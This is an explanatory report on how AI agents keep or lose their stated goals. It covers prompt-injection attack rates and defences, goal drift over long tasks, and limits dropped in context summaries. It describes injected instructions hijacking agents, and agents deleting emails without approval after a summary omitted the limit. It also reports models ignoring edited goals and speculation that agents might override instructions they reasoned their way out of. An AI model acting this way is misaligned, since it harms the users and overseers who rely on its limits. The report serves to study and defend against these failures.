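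Several results suggest that better understanding doesn't reliably make a model better at judging who has the authority to instruct it. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, with how often attacks on that model succeeded. The correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and not statistically significant, though 13 models are too few to rule out a real link. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, however, the more capable models resisted attacks better.

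Later tests do not fit even that pattern. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that attacks on agents using a web browser without additional safeguards succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5, although Mythos is generally the more capable model. For the older Opus 4.8, extra reasoning before acting cut the success rate from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding tasks but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. If injections succeeded mainly because models failed to think about what they were reading, more thinking should have helped in both settings.

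### Training a model to rank its instructions

Since the network doesn't separate instructions from data, developers train it to behave as though it did. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed ranking the developer's system message above the user's message, and the user's message above anything that arrives through a tool. In the paper's terms, a lower-ranked instruction is "aligned" if it fits the higher-ranked goals and rules, and "misaligned" otherwise. The model should follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones, or refuse to continue if it can't do the task without them.

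To teach the aligned case, they took requests with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and placed the parts at different ranks. They trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For the misaligned case, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. For web browsing, they rewarded a second model when text it inserted into search results confused the first model. They then trained the first model to give its original answer despite the inserted text.

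Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow this ranking. Robustness rose by up to 63% on their main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, including injections through tools other than the browser. The model's general abilities hardly changed. They also tested the simpler remedy of writing the ranking into the system message in plain English, which helped far less than training. This is a difficulty for goals stated in words, because a sentence that says which text has authority is itself just more text in the context, and it needs training behind it to have much effect.

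With this method, the trained model sometimes refused harmless requests that looked like attacks. The training also treated every instruction that arrived through browsing or a tool as misaligned, which Wallace and colleagues described as something to refine later. That is reasonable for a chatbot looking up a basketball score, but the storage agent needs to follow the retention schedule, which is a list of instructions in a file. Wallace and colleagues also expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

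*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models to follow a five-level hierarchy of instructions and penalises them more for violating a higher level. It reports that no earlier published recipe went beyond three or four levels or accounted for the severity of a violation. More levels suit an agent with several principals, but the model still has to judge correctly which level a sentence belongs to.

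Developers also train models to resist known attacks, but more examples aren't always better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH. They ran two automated attack tools against a small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. They retrained the model separately on each collection, then tested both versions against new attacks. At worst, attackers hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the larger collection mostly contained more versions of the same attacks. Forty tasks is a small test, but the model trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups.

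The paper's own method, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to compare every planned step with the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The trained model completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% for the original.

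The check before each action supports the argument for stating goals in words, because a model can only do the check if it understands the user's goal well. But the check works best when the injected action is unrelated to the task. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that resembled what the agent was already doing. If the storage agent's task is to delete backups, an injected deletion looks like part of that task.

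### Screening what comes in and what goes out

Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and filter each tool result, removing anything that looks like an injected instruction. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways.

A filter can also keep an agent from finishing its task. Help Net Security reports that under one attack, a detection tool called PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE did, but the agent completed the user's task only 16% of the time. PromptGuard discarded every flagged document whole, including the information the agent needed. A storage agent behind such a filter might never see the retention schedule if somebody had added an odd sentence at the bottom.

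Developers can mark untrusted text instead of removing it. Microsoft does this with a technique called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Marking keeps the information available, but the model still has to avoid following instructions in the marked text.

Anthropic's auto mode combines two layers of defence. Probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. An attacker has to get past both. The second layer doesn't depend on recognising the injected text, so it helps when the wording is new.

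### Fixing the plan before reading the files

A stricter design fixes what the agent will do before the agent reads anything a stranger could have written. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025.

At the storage company, it would work roughly like this. One model receives the administrator's request but none of the files. It writes a short program that lists the backups, finds each one's expiry date, deletes those whose date has passed, and reports the total. A second model, which has no tools, then reads each file and returns only the item the program needs, such as a date. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against a policy. The customer's note reaches only the second model, so it might make that model return a wrong date, but it can't add a step to the program.

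*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists some advantages of this approach. A company can use it without retraining the model, and it doesn't depend on recognising the wording of an attack. It is also more precise than a sandbox. A sandbox that permits email will let a hijacked agent send private data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can refuse that message because of where the data came from.

A wrong date can still be enough to delete the wrong file. Somebody also has to write the policies, which can omit things just as a utility function can. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of the programming language Python. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, some features of Python make a plan hard to check before it runs and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows.

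The biggest drawback is that the agent becomes less flexible. If the administrator's request doesn't mention audits, the first model may not plan for them, and when the agent finds "audit-2021-keep", the program has no step for reconsidering. A careful designer could add a step that stops and asks her about any file with an unusual label. But goals in words were appealing largely because the agent could interpret an instruction in light of what it found, and this design protects the goal by limiting how much those findings can change the plan.

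David C recommends a simpler rule that came out of an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Once the storage agent had opened a customer's file, it could do only what that customer could do, so it couldn't delete the company's backups. The company would have to split the job so that one agent read the files and proposed deletions, and the administrator or a separate program carried them out.

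### How often attacks succeed

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants attempted 271,588 attacks, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But at least one attack worked against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini in all 37. One template, with very small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues infer that the weakness extends beyond any one model, and recommend building defences into the design of the whole system.

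Participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote their text, and they knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They didn't test attackers who could adapt over several turns.

Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 show how quickly the rates have changed. The coding and computer-use tests used attacks from Shade, an automated tool made by the security company Gray Swan, and the browser tests used attacks by professional testers. The figures below are for models that reasoned before acting.

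| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no added safeguards | Opus 5, no added safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% of attempts; 23 of 40 scenarios | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

A scenario counts if at least one attempt succeeded. The safeguards are probes in the first two rows and auto mode in the last.

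The Decoder reported this result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article also notes that OpenAI conceded in December that the problem may never be fully solved. No successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a very good result. But if those scenarios were a random sample of the situations agents meet, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a weakness in up to about 2.3% of those situations, and attackers will look for the weak ones.

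Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Anthropic also tested several models on 1,130 attacks from a later round of the Gray Swan competition, chosen because they worked on many models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded more often against the two smaller versions of GPT-5.6, Terra (30.4%) and Luna (43.9%).

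Those three models ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks on Sol by OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded only about 0.05% of the time. OpenAI says its newer GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than Sol, but the attacker in a jailbreak is usually the user, so this doesn't establish how Astra treats instructions that a stranger has put in a file.

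Test results also depend on the attacker. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan replayed 85 real agent sessions on a new model and inserted text written by an attacker called Shade. The report advises caution in comparing models, because Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models and because a model can behave oddly when it takes over a session that another model began.

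Attacks succeed much more often in some public tests that include older and smaller models. *INFUSE* (2026) found that, averaged over the models it tested, 19.6% of attacked runs ended with a compromised agent. Attacks also made agents worse at their assigned tasks. By one measure, GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of its tasks without an attack and 62.6% under attack.

### One attempt and many

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has probability *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

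1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.5%, the chance is about 39% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 1,000.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overstate the danger. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for Opus 4.5 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a benchmark of strong attacks. VentureBeat gives results after 1 and 200 attempts for Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface without added safeguards. The table compares these results, and two of Anthropic's results from July, with the formula's predictions.

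| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured figures are lower because attacks almost always fail in some scenarios but succeed easily in others. In the computer-use test of Opus 5 without safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. The average success rate was 0.54%, but it was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13. A company whose agent works in conditions like those of the weak scenario should plan for 7.5%, but it may have no way of knowing that its conditions are similar.

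Repeated attempts against one company are also fairly easy to notice. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine the text through several failed attempts. But an attacker doesn't have to target one company, because, as Anthropic points out, a single piece of text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it.

Suppose an agent reads 1,000 outside documents a day, one in 10,000 of them contains an injection, and 0.2% of injections succeed. The agent reads an injection about every ten days, and an attacker hijacks it about once in 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years. If 10,000 companies run the same agent, attackers hijack an average of two of these agents a day, whether or not the attempts are independent.

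The harm from a hijacking depends on what the agent can do. If the storage agent follows a stranger's note and keeps too many files, the company pays a slightly higher bill until somebody notices. If the agent can also delete the only copy of the audit archive, a single successful injection could be very damaging, so it makes sense for the scaffold to block that deletion.

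## How a stated goal changes over a long task

An agent can depart from its instruction even when no stranger interferes. Suppose the storage company gives its agent a bigger job, to cut the bill across forty folders over several weeks without deleting any audit files. By the third week, the agent may no longer be following the instruction, even though nobody has changed it. Researchers call a gradual departure from the stated goal "goal drift".

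At least four things could cause the agent's goal to change. The agent might make spare copies of files to sort them safely, then keep making copies after it finishes sorting. Its summary of the first week might leave out the audit files. It might give one folder to a second agent with a new instruction that doesn't mention the audit files. Or it might write in its notes that any file nobody has opened for three years counts as an old backup, and interpret the administrator's instruction that way from then on.

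### Subgoals that outlive their purpose

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents could drop a temporary goal once it had served its purpose. Each agent managed a fictional firm's investments. Its standing instructions were to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, and then to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent had to check the fund's size with a tool, notice when it had passed the threshold, and then buy low-emission stocks and sell the others.

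They scored drift by comparing each run with one in which the agent had the emissions goal from the start and no distractions. If the agent put 80% of its available money into low-emission stocks in the comparison run and 60% in the test run, its drift score was 0.2. A second score measured how much high-emission stock the agent failed to sell.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never scored above zero for drift in 240 runs, some of which included 64 rounds of profit-seeking. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. The agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones. A storage agent with this weakness would stop making spare copies but leave the existing ones in place, and the company would keep paying to store them.

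Agents might drift because so much text separates the goal from the decision, or because that text includes their own record of chasing profit. To test these explanations, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single fragment of text. Most models then drifted much less. When the researchers instead replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents tend to continue whatever pattern they find in their context, though most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. It also fits Buckner's view that a model's steadiness depends on its context. After sixty rounds of buying profitable stocks, another such purchase is a likely continuation, regardless of the instructions at the start.

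In another test, the agents had no temporary goal but received 30 rounds of news and emails that favoured the opposite goal. None of these messages told the agent to change its goal, so this wasn't prompt injection. When the instructions only stated a goal of maximising profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. More emphatic wording, including "your one and only goal is to maximize profits", nearly eliminated the drift, but it didn't prevent drift after a temporary goal. An agent that received only the news and emails could stay faithful to its goal by repeating its earlier actions, whereas an agent returning from a temporary goal had to change what it was doing.

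### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar simulation with newer models, this time mostly with profit as the stated goal. Every model showed almost no drift through 30 rounds of pressure, except GPT-4o mini, which was included for comparison.

The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 rounds before a newer model took over with the whole record in its context. In a similar test, GPT-4o mini pursued a temporary emissions goal for 32 rounds before the handover. In a third test, the same model worked throughout, and after 15 rounds they edited its standing instructions to give it the opposite goal.

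| Model | Recovered after taking over a drifting run | Recovered after taking over from a temporary goal | Adopted the edited goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | Not consistently | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Not consistently | Not consistently | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Not consistently | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Not consistently | Not consistently | Mostly |
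| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not consistently | Not consistently | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No | Not consistently | No |

Most of the models that failed to recover after the temporary goal ended still knew what their original goal was. They put new money into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited. Arike and colleagues found the same failure to undo earlier work.

The last column bears on one of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main claims, that people can correct an agent by editing the goal in its memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning and Qwen3 kept pursuing the old goal after the edit. The researchers didn't announce the edit, so a message saying "your goal has changed" might have worked, and an administrator who edits a goal partway through a job should probably send one.

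Some of this apparent drift may be misunderstanding. When Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that the budget included stocks the fund already held, GPT-5-mini went from adhering imperfectly to adhering consistently. The other models improved little or not at all. How readily a model ranked the developer's instructions above the user's also didn't predict how well it resisted drift. Qwen3 was among the better models at ranking instructions but was one of the worst at recovering from a bad record.

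The results also depend on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agents had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Nearly all the newer models returned to the assigned priority after taking over from a drifting agent. Menon and colleagues suggest that the results differed because sorting a queue is simpler than trading stocks, or because of the models' own values. The score measures only whether an agent followed its instructions, so it counts a shift towards treating the sickest first as drift, even though most people would prefer that behavior.

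*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) had agents write software under a constraint in their standing instructions, and found that they drifted more readily in some directions than in others. It identifies three likely factors: how well the constraint fits the model's values, pressure from the environment, and the amount of accumulated context.

These experiments use fairly artificial choices between two opposed goals, and Menon and colleagues' models are about a year old. They are good evidence that newer models resist persuasion better than older ones. They also show that a model that looks entirely steady on a clean record can still go wrong on a bad one.

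### Limits that summaries leave out

In the trading experiments, the goal stayed in the context throughout. On a longer task, the scaffold may have to replace the earlier history with a summary, which can change the instruction itself.

Suppose each summary has a 98% chance of keeping the limit on audit files. For the limit to survive 50 summaries, every one of them has to keep it:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

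A limit that almost always survives one summary will probably not survive a long task with many summaries. For it to have a 95% chance of lasting through 50 summaries, each summary would have to keep it about 99.9% of the time.

This calculation assumes that a limit's chance of surviving a summary is the same each time and independent of earlier summaries, and that a lost limit never comes back. In practice some limits are easier to keep than others. If half of them always survived and the other half had a 96% chance per summary, the average would still be 98% at the first summary, but about 57% of the limits would survive all 50 summaries.

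Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured the loss of instructions when an agent's context is summarized, using recent models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one experiment, agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

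About a third of the rules survived ten summaries. If every summary had lost a third of the remaining rules, only about 2% would have survived. The observed rate works out at a loss of roughly 7% per summary after the first, so a rule that gets into the first summary seems to have a good chance of getting into the next. This inference is rough, because models differed a lot and the runs with ten summaries weren't necessarily typical of the rest.

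This was hard to detect from the agents' scores on the work itself. For the two models with the largest contexts, scores hardly changed when the scaffold summarised more often. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can usually recover its progress by rereading its own files, whereas a rule may exist only in the conversation. The storage agent can list the remaining backups again, but it can't look up the administrator's request to spare the audit files because that isn't saved in any folder. In records of real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

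A summary also has to leave out details before anyone knows which ones will matter. A limit on audit files looks unimportant while the agent is sorting old photographs. *KVMem* (2026) states formally that a model given only a summary can't distinguish between different histories that produce that same summary. The agent could therefore receive the same text whether an administrator exempted the audit files or never mentioned them. *SemaClaw* (2026) adds that such errors are silent and that later reasoning builds on them. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) analyzes mathematically what a summary of limited length can preserve, but it models only one summary at a time.

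### What happens when a limit disappears

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* on a reported incident in which an agent deleted someone's emails. They told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion, and added "don't act until I tell you to". In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the scaffold summarised the conversation. After the summary, they sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions.

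The summary kept the limit in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Based on the reported figures, the agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the limit and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. This is strong evidence that the omission affected the agent's behavior, although the 100 sessions came from only 20 random starting points.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) isolates the cause more directly by giving agents the full context, a summary that kept the limits, or a summary that omitted them. Agents never broke the limits in the first two conditions but broke them 87% of the time in the third. The tests used four kinds of work that readily produce violations, so 87% isn't a typical rate. Summarising was apparently harmless as long as the summary kept the limits. An agent whose summary omits a limit is in much the same position as the agents that Huang and colleagues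 never told about one.

Losses can be far larger than the 2% in the invented example. Wang and colleagues inserted limits into three kinds of conversation and tested several summarising methods. On average, only 17% of the limits remained after a single summary. They built many of the conversations by joining unrelated ones together, which probably made the limits easier to discard. But when they tested 126 limits that people had written in real software requests, no method kept more than 28.6%.

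More limits survived summarising when the history was shorter. In one set of conversations, about 90% survived when the text was a tenth as long. But summarising earlier also means summarising more often, and a limit with a 90% chance of surviving each summary has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten.

One fix is to copy the administrator's original words forward unchanged with every summary, so that they are still intact after 50 summaries. This doesn't cover limits she adds later in the conversation, so Wang and colleagues built a tool that extracts limits wherever they occur and stores them separately from the summary. It kept over 90% of them in all three kinds of conversation.

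Copying the text doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. When Wang and colleagues restated the limit in the first message after the summary, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one session, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails, and restating the limit would not have corrected that description. *Governance Decay* (2026) also distinguishes limits that a summary deletes from limits that remain in a long context but have less effect. It cites work by Gamage, who found that agents follow prohibitions less reliably as a conversation goes on. Copying the text forward doesn't solve that problem, or stop an agent from repeating its old behaviour, because in both cases the instruction is already in the context.

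### Handing work to another agent

When the storage agent gives a folder to a helper, it writes an instruction that is in effect a very short summary of the job. Suppose it splits the work among 20 helpers and each instruction has a 98% chance of mentioning the audit files. If the omissions are independent, the chance that all 20 instructions mention them is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. So there is about a one in three chance that at least one helper isn't told about the audit files.

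Copying the administrator's words into the main agent's own context won't fix this, because the helpers read only what the main agent sends. The scaffold would have to attach her words to every new instruction. Even then, the main agent could describe the task misleadingly, for example by telling a helper that everything in its folder has already passed review.

These numbers are only an illustration. Salle and colleagues left delegation for later work, and Menon and colleagues tested the opposite kind of handover, in which the new agent received the entire record. That record preserved the stated goal but also passed on the old agent's bad habits. Giving the new agent only the original instruction and a plain list of the remaining tasks might preserve the goal without passing on the habits. Menon and colleagues didn't test this, and a new agent without that history might repeat mistakes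 the old one had already corrected.

### Conclusions that an agent stores

The note about files nobody has opened for three years changes the goal in a different way. The administrator's sentence hasn't changed, and the agent may be trying hard to follow it, but it now interprets "old backups" using a definition she never gave.

An agent should usually remember what it has been told, such as the administrator's explanation that the company has a retention schedule. But a guess can look the same as a fact once it is in the agent's notes, and the agent may have no record of where it came from. Storing the source with each note would help the agent distinguish "the administrator confirmed this on Monday" from "inferred from access dates".

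Herd forecasts that capable agents with memory will reconsider their own goals, which would involve a larger change of this kind. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* describes a fairly concrete way this could happen.

When an agent on a long task finishes a subgoal, it asks why it was pursuing that subgoal so it can decide what to do next. The answer is usually a larger subgoal, and above that the user's request. The agent might then deliver the result, or it might ask why it is pursuing the request too, since only a label distinguishes the request from the subgoals below it. It also has a practical reason to ask, because an agent that misunderstands its goal will pursue it badly. Herd thinks the answer lies in patterns in the model's weights that neither the agent nor its developers understand well.

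The storage agent might conclude that its real goal is to follow instructions, and little would change. It might instead conclude that "following instructions" just means acting on earlier text in its context, and that it can write that text itself. Or it might decide that preventing harm outranks everything else and requires controlling what people do. Herd argues that several goals would fit the behaviour of current models, and doubts that the intended one is more probable than all the others combined.

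He expects ordinary task training to give only limited protection. It penalises a model for abandoning its task, but the penalty has no further effect once the model stops doing this in training. The resulting tendency to stay on task may be only just strong enough for the situations included in training. An agent reasoning about how its goals would apply if it ran the whole company would be well outside those situations.

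### Evidence and objections

Herd wrote in September 2025 that he had found no experiment directly testing this forecast. The closest work, by Lucassen and colleagues in 2024, examined whether GPT-4-era models moved sensibly between subgoals and the goals above them.

Herd collects some observations, which he says are "not data". Versions of GPT-4o have claimed in long conversations to be conscious and to want to survive. Anthropic reported that in tests where Claude 4 models had specific tasks or roles, they drifted within 50 turns into what it called a "spiritual bliss" state in about 13% of interactions. These cases show that a model's apparent goals can change during a long exchange, but not that reasoning about its goals caused the change. Herd also led Claude Opus 4.1 through the argument. It could follow and produce much of the reasoning, but needed a lot of prompting to reason in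 depth, and it expressed some interest in preventing its own goals from shifting.

One reader objected that an agent might be able to think about a goal without being able to change it, just as people can ask why they get thirsty but can't decide to stop being thirsty. Developers have used an enormous amount of computation to train models to follow instructions, so the reader found it hard to imagine a model overcoming that training simply by reasoning. Herd replied that hunger strikers do something similar, since they still feel hungry but act on a goal they reached by reasoning. The reader had already suggested that nearly all hunger strikers keep drinking because thirst is so hard to resist. These analogies can't establish how far an agent could depart from its training, which presumably depends on how strong the trained tendency is.

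Another reader expected future models to show today's patterns more strongly, with better typical behavior and more serious incidents in unusual cases. He saw no solid evidence for a sudden change and doubted that memory could easily override what a model had learned in training. Herd agreed that agents would start out much like today's models, but he worried about what they would do from there. A third reader proposed a useful test, giving a model slightly contradictory goals and seeing whether it settles on one of them over a very long context.

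### Agents that keep learning

A series of posts from June 2026 extends the forecast to continual learning, in which an AI system keeps learning after its release. Herd lists the series among his own posts, so it isn't independent support for his view. Its introduction, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, describes several of the main questions as underexplored.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* explains what might make an agent reflect on its highest goals. Two of those goals might conflict, as honesty and harmlessness sometimes do. The agent might face a situation where people's preferences are unclear, like the mining submersible that finds intelligent life. New beliefs about the world, such as which beings are conscious, might change what it thinks its values require. Developers may also ask the agent to reflect. Anthropic, for example, writes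 in its constitution that it hopes Claude will examine its core values and come to endorse them.

Such reflection could lead an agent to treat its separate values as examples of one simpler value, as a person might move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. The post calls this value systematization. A storage agent that started with "save money", "keep records" and "ask before deleting" might come to see all three as ways of serving the company's interests. It could then decide that it didn't need to ask before deleting whenever it was sure what those interests were. According to the post, systematization can also improve an agent's values, but its results are hard to predict.

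Memory would make these conclusions last, and shared memory could spread them to other agents. Agents working on the same programming task can already share a file of notes, so a bad definition of "old" in that file would reach all of them. The post predicts that whole goals could spread this way, but the closest cases it cites are indirect. In those cases, chatbot characters persuaded users to post text that would help other people summon the same character.

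Testing an agent before release would also become harder, because a developer can't easily recreate the chain of events behind months of memories. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* describes the hope that better training of the assistant's character will make that character much harder to override, even if somebody retrains the weights directly, but this is still a research direction rather than a result.

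The risks depend heavily on how the agent stores what it learns. Text files are easy to copy, which could help an unwanted goal spread, but people and monitoring software can read them. If the storage agent keeps its definition of "old" in a text file, the administrator can find and delete it. If the agent had instead learned the definition through a change in its weights, she would probably have to infer it from which files went missing.

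## What training adds to the goal in the prompt

A stated goal can also fail at the first step, before it has been shortened in a summary or a stranger has interfered. Two models given the same sentence in the same scaffold can delete different files because training gave them different tendencies. The storage company needs to know which aim its agent will act on when the agent can't satisfy all of them.

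An agent's operative objective is the aim that best predicts what it does across varied situations. It doesn't have to be something the agent wants or a sentence somewhere inside it.

### How to find an operative objective

Suppose the administrator tells the agent to lower the bill and never to delete audit files. The agent may act on that whole instruction, or training may have given it the simpler aim of making the bill as low as possible. In a folder of duplicate photographs, both aims lead to the same deletions, so even a thousand runs without a mistake wouldn't show which one the agent has. To find out, you need a situation where the two aims lead to different actions, such as an account where the bill can be lowered only by deleting the audit archive.

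To take invented numbers, an agent that acts on the whole instruction might delete the archive by mistake in 5% of these tests, while one with the simpler aim might delete it in 80%. Each deletion would then multiply the odds in favour of the simpler aim by 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. If the odds started at 1 to 99, two deletions would raise them to 256 to 99, a probability of about 72%. Each time the agent spared the archive, the odds would fall to about a fifth of what they were.

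This test distinguishes between only two aims. An agent that tries to please whoever is scoring it would also delete the archive if the scorer looked only at the bill. You could detect this by changing what the scorer checks, or removing the scorer, and seeing whether the agent behaves differently. An agent may also pursue one aim in some circumstances and another in others, so a few similar tests can miss much of this variation.

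A wrong choice doesn't always reveal a wrong aim, either, since the agent may have mistaken the archive for a duplicate. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this by measuring a model's abilities on parts of a task, then testing whether the model uses them on the whole task. For example, the company could first ask its agent to list the protected files. If the agent lists the archive and then deletes it, it probably knew the archive was protected.

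Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) explain in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that when an agent fails in an unfamiliar situation, the right fix depends on whether it is acting incompetently or competently pursuing the wrong goal. Teaching the agent more about how the world works should help with incompetence, but it can make a wrong goal more dangerous because the agent gets better at achieving it.

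### A useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran tests of this kind and also examined the model's internal representations. Their study, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI. They showed it a grid drawn in text and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time.

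All of the agent's moves were optimal on open grids, and about two thirds were optimal in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. That is a better result than for the maze agent that had learned to head for the upper right corner, because rotating the maze would reveal that habit.

The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. They then removed the door and left the key. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had imagined almost exactly this case in 2023 and predicted that a language agent would collect only as many keys as it needed. But the agent picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Some of those keys may have been on its route, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal, but three quarters of the rest went towards the key.

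In another grid, two paths were equally short and one had a key on it. An agent indifferent to the key would take that path about half the time, but this one picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It also reached the goal less often than on the same grid without the key (71.4% against 75.5%). With about a hundred runs of each, that gap could easily be chance.

So the 2023 prediction was mostly right, and much more accurate than it would have been for the agent that hoarded keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the remaining pull toward keys comes from a conflict between the goal in the prompt and associations from training, where a key in a game usually means progress. That seems plausible, but it's a conjecture, because they didn't change the training to see whether the pull went away.

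The researchers trained a small classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity, what the model represented at each square of the grid. The resulting map was good at the approximate positions of the agent and the goal but poor on walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Many moves that seem to show the wrong goal may therefore come from mistaken beliefs about the grid, as when an agent deletes the archive because it believes it's a duplicate. However, some of those moves must match the map by luck, since there are only four possible moves.

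The study is weak evidence of how such an agent would behave in a company's account. It tested one model on fully visible grids, which the researchers chose partly because even leading models did badly when they could see only part of a grid. Simple edits to the model's internal activity changed its moves only when made in every layer at once, so the map correlates with the behaviour but may not cause it. The useless key was also a very mild temptation. Learning how a strong rival to the stated goal arises would require experiments that vary the training.

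### The instruction is one input

You can write an agent's behaviour as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action:

π(action | goal text, context; weights)

The goal text is what the principals wrote, and the context is everything else the model receives at a given step. An administrator can change the goal text at any time, and the scaffold changes the context after every tool call. Neither change alters the weights, and the same goal text can produce different actions with different weights.

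Training adjusts the weights to raise the expected reward, E[R(goal text, context, action)]. R is whatever score the engineers were able to write, and it need not match the goal text.

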